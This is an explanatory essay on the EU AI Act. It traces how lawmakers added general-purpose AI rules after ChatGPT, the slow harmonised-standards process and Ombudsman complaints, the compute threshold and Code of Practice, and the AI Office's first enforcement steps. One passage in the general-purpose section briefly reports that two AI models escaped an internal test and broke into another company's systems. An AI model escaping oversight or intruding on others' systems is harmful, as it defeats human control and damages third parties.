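# The EU AI Act as a test of whether democratic lawmaking can keep up with AI

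## What is the AI Act, and how did its authors respond when ChatGPT appeared?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules apply in stages, the last of them in August 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). It binds companies that put AI systems on the EU market, organisations that use them there, and companies elsewhere whose systems produce output used in the EU. Nineteen months into the negotiations, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers added a new set of rules to a text that had seemed nearly finished. People on both sides of the debate over whether legislatures can govern AI cite that episode.

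Legal scholars call it the pacing problem when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Tekla Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), traces the idea to the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who wrote in 2011 about robotics and biotechnology, among other things. Emborg illustrates the speed of change by noting that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. But those figures measure how fast the public adopted a product, and the underlying technology may be much older. Researchers were already writing to the Commission in the summer of 2021 about GPT-3, a forerunner of the model in ChatGPT.

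"Keeping up" can mean at least four things, and a law can do well on one and badly on another. The simplest is coverage, meaning that the text deals with the technology that exists. The second is timing, or whether the rules apply soon enough to make a difference. The third is enforcement, which requires an authority that can see what companies are doing and act on it. The fourth is democratic choice, meaning that elected bodies make the main decisions themselves instead of leaving them to officials or private experts. These aims can conflict. For example, the Commission can update an EU law quickly through a delegated act, which changes set parts of the law unless Parliament or the Council objects. Emborg wants wide powers of that kind, but concedes that they would somewhat reduce democratic legitimacy.

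### How the EU makes a law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, then amend it on equal terms. Member states take turns holding the Council presidency for six months each, and the holder drafts compromise texts for the others to debate. The work is slow and detailed. When Slovenia held the presidency in 2021, it asked for written comments on the first 29 articles of the AI Act and received them from 18 governments, according to its progress report (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2021). In Parliament, committees and lead negotiators known as rapporteurs prepare a position, and the full Parliament votes on it.

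Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in a trilogue and settle on a single text, which both institutions must then adopt. The draft can be reopened at almost every stage.

### How the Act sorts AI

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a toy or a lift against legal requirements and puts a CE mark on it before selling it. The duties for an AI system therefore depend on what the system is for. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes the four resulting groups of systems.

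The Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour. The next tier covers high-risk systems, which are either part of a regulated product such as a medical device or used for a sensitive task such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data and make sure that people can oversee the system. They can show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are technical documents that private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies that offer chatbots or tools for making deepfakes mostly have to make sure people know that they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial content. All other systems, such as spam filters, carry no new duties.

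The product-safety approach works for a product with one purpose, but a general-purpose AI model has no single purpose to assess, because it can perform many tasks and companies can build it into many products. *The European Union AI Act* (2024), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, identifies this as the point where the approach becomes difficult to apply.

The proposal let the Commission add to the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, but only within eight areas that the proposal already named. The Commission could not use this power to add general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT as a category, because they are not a specific use.

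### From the proposal to the final text, 2021 to 2024

The proposal of 21 April 2021 did not define general-purpose AI. It would have required a company offering a chatbot to tell users they were talking to a chatbot, and a company selling a hiring tool to meet the full high-risk duties. But the developer of a language model that could do both jobs, and many others, had no duties for the model itself.

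Outsiders noticed the problem within months. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, a response to the Commission's public consultation that August, named GPT-3 and DeepMind's MuZero. They expected other firms to adapt such ready-made systems for, say, legal or medical decisions. It was unclear whether the original developer or the adapting firm would then have to meet the high-risk requirements, and they saw a potential loophole. They urged the Commission to deal with it "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, submitted its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) to the same consultation. Madiega records that the European Enterprises Alliance, a business group, worried about firms whose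 general-purpose models third parties might put to unintended high-risk uses. In October the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, about systems with "indeterminate uses" in its letter *A serious loophole in Europe's draft AI Regulation?* (2021).

The Council's first response was to exempt general-purpose AI, in effect, through a section the Slovenian presidency added in November 2021. Under the text quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), selling such a system "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the law. Whoever gave the system a specific purpose would count as its provider and have to meet those obligations. A small firm building a recruitment tool on a large American model would thus have been responsible for a model it had not made and could not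 inspect.

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) criticised that division of labour in March 2022. The institute argued that general-purpose systems are software and spread into new fields much faster than the EU can pass new laws, so the Act should cover them by default. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, France, which had taken over the presidency, deleted the Slovenian exemption. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that the French draft placed some duties on providers of general-purpose systems that others might use in high-risk ways, and required them to cooperate with the firms building on their work.

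OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 6 December the Council adopted its position, which was already largely settled. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) covered general-purpose AI but postponed most decisions about how to regulate it. Certain requirements for high-risk systems would apply to general-purpose systems used inside them, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the likely impact and then specified how they should apply in an implementing act, a kind of secondary rule.

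Parliament was still far from a position. Reuters reported in March 2023 (via the Cyprus Mail) that members were working through more than 3,000 amendments and that a five-hour meeting in February had settled nothing. With European elections due in 2024, they were also under pressure to produce something. Some members would have preferred a separate law for general-purpose AI, but the political groups agreed in late April to deal with it in the Act, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*.

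On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as K&L Gates' *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reports. The text used the term "foundation model" for a large model that others adapt. It gave developers of these models a separate set of duties rather than classing the models as high-risk by default. These were the first duties in a negotiating text to apply regardless of how a model was used. According to Berkman Klein Center's *The EU AI Act*, a commentary from Harvard, developers would have to identify and reduce risks before release, make the model perform adequately, limit its energy use and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to guard against unlawful output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

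The trilogue opened the same month and stalled in the autumn over these provisions. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reports that, as of 1 December, France, Germany and Italy did not support the approach to foundation models proposed by Spain, which then held the presidency. The wording stayed open almost to the end. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from 6 December, has letters in place of article numbers and square brackets around parts of the exemption for open-source models. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes a final negotiating session of 36 hours. The Council and Parliament announced a deal on 9 December.

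The final text replaces "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All providers of these models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also write technical documentation and give information to firms that build on the model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these last two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. The Act uses a threshold of computing power to help identify these models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out the duties in more detail.

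Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed in May. The Act was published on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August, just over 39 months after it was proposed and twenty months after the release of ChatGPT.

### Did lawmakers adapt or rush?

Risto Uuk argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) that the process worked and that ChatGPT did not take EU lawmakers by surprise. He writes that critics had pointed out the gap in August 2021, that successive Council presidencies worked on it, and that ChatGPT only "made it politically impossible to ignore". Uuk heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute and helped to shape the general-purpose provisions, so he is partly assessing his own work.

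Uuk is right about the early warnings, which came nearly sixteen months before ChatGPT. His account of the adaptation is more generous than the drafts justify. He counts the Slovenian text as the first move towards separate treatment for general-purpose AI, but its effect was to exempt developers. At the time, Shrishak and Uuk (2022) complained in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* that this first compromise text "still fails to address the harms". The French draft supports him better, since it shows a majority forming for some duties before the public had heard of ChatGPT. However, the Council's December position left the substance of those duties for later and still tied them to high-risk use. Duties on the model itself arrived only with Parliament's text of June 2023. Without ChatGPT, the EU would probably still have had some rule for general-purpose AI, though a much thinner one.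 Gstrein and colleagues go further than Uuk and see in the final Act a shift from reactive to proactive governance. That is hard to reconcile with the general-purpose AI chapter, which ChatGPT prompted and which took its final shape a year after ChatGPT's release.

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the original proposal at the Commission and has since left, says lawmakers acted in haste. He gave his account to the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025, and Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an article hostile to the Act, quotes and summarises it in English. In his account, ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council was due to finish its draft, creating "enormous time pressure" and feeding "apocalyptic scenarios". Lawmakers added a new section to a nearly complete law instead of starting a careful separate process, and they kept risk categories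 that the Commission had designed for a world without generative AI. Everyone wanted to show voters a result before the terms of the Commission and Parliament ended in 2024. In this account, one source of the alarm was the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The Future of Life Institute, which appears in the other account as an early warner, had organised the letter.

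Mazzini also has a stake, because he led the draft that contained the gap lawmakers rushed to fill. Still, much of the record supports his account of the pressure. The elections were a real deadline, members of Parliament had discussed a separate law, and the bracketed text of 6 December does not look like one that anyone had had time to test.

It is less clear that the haste produced the Act's worst rules. Silicon Continent itself concedes that the high-risk categories and the tangle of supervisory bodies came before the rush. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, the trade economist Erixon, who would rather cancel the Act than pause it, also doesn't put all the blame on the general-purpose provisions. When lawmakers postponed parts of the Act in 2026, they delayed the high-risk rules, which come from the 2021 design, and kept the original date for the late additions. That doesn't make the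 late additions good rules, but it suggests that the Act's troubles didn't begin with ChatGPT.

Mazzini's complaint about laws made under time pressure is also easy to confuse with the opposite complaint, that the EU moves slowly. Silicon Continent opens with a quotation on each, the second from Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. A legislature can be slow for two years and then rush in the third, as roughly happened here, and pushing it to move faster would have made the rush worse.

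A third view appeared on 24 November 2023, two weeks before the deal, in CEPS's *EU policymakers* (2023), a commentary from a Brussels think tank whose author calls himself "a great fan" of the Act. It argues that lawmakers are driven by a fear of missing out. They dread seeing years of work go out of date, so they keep rewriting the text to catch the latest development and never finish. The commentary grants that Parliament's additions met real needs and were competently drafted, but objects that while the EU rewrote, China regulated generative AI and the United States obtained voluntary commitments from the large companies and then issued an executive order. Provisions invented during a trilogue also escape the usual consultation, and the Commission's 2021 impact assessment had not considered any of them.

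He would have passed the law earlier and left general-purpose AI to guidance from the new AI Office, to voluntary codes, or to "sunrise clauses", which give an industry notice that binding rules will follow if named problems persist. He and a colleague had proposed the voluntary codes the year before, so he too was defending a position he already held.

The point about evidence is strong, especially for the systemic-risk tier. Parliament had voted in public on duties for foundation models, but negotiators drew the line between ordinary and systemic-risk models in closed talks. The alternatives also have weaknesses. A sunrise clause only announces a law that legislators still have to pass. Voluntary codes would have let companies choose whether to be covered when they had the most to gain from staying out.

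### Did the long procedure help?

The length of the process plainly improved the Act's coverage. ChatGPT arrived while Parliament was still deliberating, so lawmakers could still respond to it. The Berkman Klein Center commentary credits the EU's many-staged procedure for that opportunity. Had both chambers finished in the autumn of 2022, the law would have contained something like the Council's clause, which set a few requirements tied to high-risk uses and left the details to the Commission.

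That faster law would have been better in at least one respect. The Commission would have had to consult and assess the impact before acting, a step that CEPS found missing from the trilogue. But officials would have decided the central question of what developers of large models owe the public. Because the text was still open, Parliament and the Council decided it themselves, although they did so under poor conditions and it took longer to get any rules.

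The Berkman Klein Center authors also ask how often anyone can count on "such fortunate timing". Judging by these dates, the answer is not often. Lawmakers could rewrite the Act freely for about 32 months, from the proposal to the December 2023 deal, and ChatGPT, the most important AI product of the period, happened to appear in the middle of that time. Responding to a comparable surprise in 2025 would have required an amendment. Amendments can be quick. The first one took about eight months from proposal to entry into force in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules and also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

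## Has leaving the technical detail to standards bodies made the rules faster?

For high-risk systems, the AI Act mostly states aims. For example, the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable", and training data must be representative enough, but the Act sets no level for either. Parliament and the Council left that detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. This spared lawmakers a lot of technical argument and probably helped them finish the Act, but it hasn't given companies usable rules any sooner. The first standard took 41 months from the Commission's request to approval, about two months longer than the Act took from proposal to entry into force.

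### How the method works

Under the "New Approach", which the EU has used since 1985, a law contains only "essential requirements" and standards organisations work out the technical detail, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. Once a standard is finished, the Commission decides whether to list it in the EU's Official Journal.

Listing creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a company following the standard is treated as complying with the requirements it covers. For example, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants could follow a listed standard on quality management and not have to show separately that its quality management satisfies the Act. That standard wouldn't cover its training data or human oversight. Standards are voluntary, so the firm may show compliance in another way, though Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the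 AIQI Consortium, notes that this is more complex and costs more. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and without a standard they have to do so against the Act's general wording.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, points out that the original design was supposed to keep political decisions with the EU's institutions. For a lift, political and technical decisions are fairly easy to separate. The law requires the lift to be safe, and engineers work out how strong the cable has to be. The two are much harder to separate for AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* cites the scholars Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observe that the Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. How much bias a hiring tool may have is partly a technical question and partly a question of what society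 will accept.

### One requirement, from request to listing

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for tasks such as design, testing and monitoring after sale. It is the only requirement with a standard in the Official Journal.

In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on ten aspects of AI, including quality management, by April 2025. Lawmakers had not yet agreed on the Act, so the Commission based its request on the 2021 proposal. JTC 21, a joint committee the two bodies had set up in June 2021, was responsible for the drafting.

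JTC 21 first had to decide whether it needed to write a new standard at all. According to an expert interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory, large American technology companies pushed for using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on how organisations manage AI. The Commission judged it unsuitable. In ISO/IEC 42001, "risk" means risk to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and keep what fitted. Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

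In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's drafts and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The committee missed its April deadline, and in June the Commission issued a new request, this time based on the final law. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives the new deadline as August 2025 and says the committee missed that one too. JTC 21's slides for national governments, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give it as August 2026. Most of the standards missed that date as well.

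A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments from anyone interested. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced in October 2025 that the enquiry on the quality management draft would start within weeks. National bodies then normally hold a formal vote on the final text, but CEN and CENELEC had just decided to let key AI standards skip this vote if the enquiry went well. The standard, EN 18286, came out in summer 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*.

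The Commission still had to assess the standard. In earlier fields it had relied on the consultancy EY for such checks, but EY has people on JTC 21, and for AI the Commission uses its own staff. They check whether a standard gives the protection the law requires, whether it is clear enough to leave no arbitrary choices, and whether others could reproduce its tests. They also check that its requirements concern the product and not the company's competence or resources, a criterion that is awkward to apply to a standard about how a company manages quality.

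The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that EN 18286 was listed in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Parliament or a member state can still object to a listed standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the listing.

That was 18 months after the original deadline. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026, when companies would have had no listed standard to follow. Lawmakers have postponed those rules, partly for this reason. In October 2026 the remaining standards were still unfinished.

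### Why the committee was late

One explanation is that JTC 21 had few existing methods to codify. Standards usually record methods that an industry already uses, but Smith writes that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. Engineers agree on how to test the strength of cement, but there is no such agreement on how to show that a dataset is fair enough.

The committee also had hundreds of experts from 35 countries, according to Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, which calls it the largest and most inclusive committee structure anyone in the field has seen. JTC 21's slides mention that many of these experts had never drafted a standard before. The committee had to work by consensus, and the JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, found that even agreeing on which standards to write had tested "the limits of decision-making processes".

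Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were deliberately stalling because they preferred to have the rules written at international level. This is possible, but the other explanations could account for the delay on their own.

JTC 21's original deadline of 23 months was partly to blame. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission now estimates an average standard takes six years. By that measure 41 months is rather quick, and the Commission had asked for a set of unusually hard standards in about a third of the normal time. The Act was also still changing while the committee worked, and the final text appeared only in July 2024, nine months before the deadline.

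Delays in other fields suggest that much of the problem lies in the standards system rather than in AI. Smith's examples include cement, where the revision of the main standard, EN 197-1, has gone on for more than a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of checking their own products. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, entered into force in December 2024. Its first standard came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. EN 18286 also took about two years after the AI Act entered into force.

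This doesn't mean that Parliament and the Council should have written the details themselves. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation, who objects to private bodies deciding questions of rights, concedes that a law containing all the technical detail would be even more complex. It would also be harder to revise, since each correction might need an amendment. Setting a fixed date in the Act for rules that depended on standards was riskier than delegating the detail, because neither lawmakers nor the Commission controlled how fast the standards committee worked.

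### Who writes the standards?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal who else attended a meeting or whom those people work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to work out the membership from LinkedIn profiles and other public material, and found 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Universities and think tanks accounted for 23 (16 per cent), and civil society for 13 (9 per cent). Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four for Microsoft and four for IBM.

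The group acknowledges that its sample is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. It sees no reason to expect that some kinds of experts are more likely than others to list their membership online. But consultants have a commercial reason to advertise this kind of work, which could inflate their share of the sample.

The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire with a different result, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Some consultants may have classed themselves as independents, which could explain part of the gap. Neither figure is reliable enough to settle the question, but a published membership list would be.

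Headcounts also leave out much of how influence works. National delegations vote on the drafts, and a company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point and turned out to "have the same line manager". Trade unions, consumer groups, environmental groups and small businesses are each represented by an organisation with EU funding and a right to take part, but no vote. Even so, the small-business organisation chairs the working group that drafted the quality management standard, and civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they do make a difference in the working groups.

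### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and do more to balance the interests on the committee. The Commission already applies similar rules to its own expert groups.

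In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and held that the Commission must subject the work on them to "detailed monitoring". Corporate Europe Observatory concluded from this that the drafting should meet the openness requirements that apply to lawmaking.

The Commission accepted the duty to monitor. It pointed to its power to request and reject standards, the progress reports it receives every six months, and the seven officials who follow JTC 21 as observers. But it regarded the technical content as the responsibility of the standards organisations, and said it had no power to interfere as long as the standard matched the law and the drafters followed the proper procedure. It also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal lists it. A 2024 judgment gives the public a right to see finished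 standards, but the Commission said this right does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It said it would have to refuse requests for those documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

This reading of the case law is defensible, but it guarantees access only after the committee has made its choices. Outsiders can comment during the public enquiry, but they don't know who argued for what. The Commission knows little more, since the committee's online platform shows officials which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

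The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken "concrete steps" to keep the standards bodies accountable, and standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The press release two days later led with this advice, under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

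In the Ombudsman's view, the Commission did its job under the existing rules. It was up to Parliament and the Council to decide whether a private committee should make choices about fundamental rights, and they allowed it when they adopted the Act.

### What the October 2025 measures cost

After the deadlines passed, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package in October 2025. A small group of experts already active on JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see them "for information and final comments". If the enquiry went well, the drafts would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

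Each of these steps saves time by giving fewer people a say. A serious flaw found during the enquiry may still go into the version that companies use first. Choosing among experts who are already active also favours organisations that can pay staff to attend, although consumer and trade union experts have been active too. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, says the fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where the choices about rights are concentrated. It reports that several committee members warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences.

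CEN-CENELEC replied that the enquiry remained open to everyone and that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and other interests. They also described the measures as temporary. Little evidence so far shows how much time the measures saved. The quality management draft was almost ready for its enquiry when the boards met, so its completion is little evidence of whether the small drafting group sped up the work. The boards wanted the key standards by the end of 2026.

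### The Commission's reform proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standard-setting for all sectors. According to EUbusiness, it would set clearer deadlines and let companies use interim documents to support compliance until the full standard is finished. Other standards organisations could contribute in urgent or highly specialised cases. The Commission expects these changes to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The proposal would also strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and add transparency requirements.

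Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and expects the open-source community to benefit. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, objects in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the plan risks reducing small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation.

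Even four years would have been too slow for the AI Act, because a standard requested in May 2023 would have arrived in May 2027, nine months after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. For such cases, the proposal would use "common specifications", technical texts that the Commission issues itself when a standard is missing or inadequate. Officials who answer to Parliament would then do the drafting, though with less industry expertise. But the AI Act already allows common specifications, and in February 2026, when the standards were long overdue and the rules were still due to apply that August, the Commission said it had no plans to write any.

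## Can the rules for general-purpose models keep up with the models?

Instead of waiting for a standards committee, the EU had thirteen experts write a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which took about nine months. The duties it explains began to apply on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the experts finished. The rules have kept up fairly well with the models that companies sell, but less well with those they are still testing. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incident.

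### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 of the Act sets out the basic duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. They must document how they built and tested a model, and show the documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, if it asks. They must also give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy that respects opt-outs from data mining by authors and publishers, and publish a summary of the training content using the AI Office's template.

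Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models, including by having people deliberately try to make them misbehave, and protect both the models and the hardware they run on from attack. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has said that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

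### The compute threshold

The upper tier is for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody has an agreed way to measure that, so the Act uses a stand-in. It presumes that a model belongs in the tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers usually estimate the number like this:

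operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. Meta released the model in July 2024, shortly before the Act entered into force. GPT-3, the model that worried outsiders in 2021, had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

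A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering factors such as its number of users, and it can change the threshold by delegated act.

The measure misses some capable models. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, it still did about as well as leading American models of the time. The threshold also counts only the computation used in training. A model can often solve harder problems if it has more time for each one, or if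 users give it a web browser and tools for running code, but none of this changes the total. A model that was remarkable in 2023 can also stay in the upper tier after much smaller models have become more capable than it.

Training compute does have practical advantages. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas testing capabilities requires a working model and an agreed test. The threshold is tolerable as a first filter because the Commission can add individual models that fall below it, as long as someone notices them.

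### How the experts wrote the Code

Articles 53 and 55 set out what providers must achieve but give little detail on how. The Code supplies that detail, much as harmonised standards are supposed to do for high-risk systems.

The Commission appointed the thirteen experts in September 2024, and they collected comments in plenary sessions and workshops, as Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. By the Commission's count, more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Publishers complained that the drafts conflicted with copyright law, and technology companies found them too restrictive. The experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and the final text came out on 10 July.

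The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter explains what a copyright policy should contain. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They promise to write down how they will manage that risk and to send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The Code also defines "undue delay" in days. Providers have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

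Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act and has to satisfy the AI Office in some other way.

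The standard on quality management took 41 months, more than four times as long as the Code. The Code was quicker largely because thirteen people could listen to everyone and then decide, without needing consensus in a large committee. The Code also arrived in time to be useful, unlike the standards for high-risk systems.

The drawback of the Code is less legal certainty. It is voluntary and, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity, so a company can only cite its adherence to the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act.

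Some of the drafting work has also only been postponed. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted entirely to interpreting one of the Code's commitments, the one on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It came out in October 2026, 15 months after the Code. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no timetable. A revision wouldn't need a vote in Parliament, so it could be quick.

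The drafting also led to a conflict-of-interest complaint about two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, which the AI Office had hired along with the think tank CEPS to support the process. Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, filed the complaint with the European Ombudsman before the Code was finished. Kroet reports that the groups cited Wavestone's 2023 statement that it would help Microsoft bring its AI assistant Copilot into French companies, and the Microsoft partner award it won in 2024. They also noted that Intellera is part of the Accenture group, which earns substantial revenue from selling generative AI services. The Commission's tender had ruled out conflicts of interest that might harm the work.

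The groups also said that large technology companies had better access to the drafting than others, which the Commission denied. The groups' evidence shows that the consultancies had an interest in the outcome, but not that they changed the text, which the thirteen experts wrote. The public could at least read successive drafts and see who wrote them, which is more than JTC 21, the standards committee, allows.

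### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Providers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. The law firm WSGR notes that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The powers escalate, and Gao (2026) lists them by article number in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92) and require a provider to fix problems (Article 93). Evaluations can include access to source code, according to Lawfare. In serious cases the Office can have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information, as Stan (2026)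 notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than that title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

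Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the Commission's questions to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A year after that requirement took effect, many companies had still not met it or explained how they complied, though it is one of the easiest in the Act.

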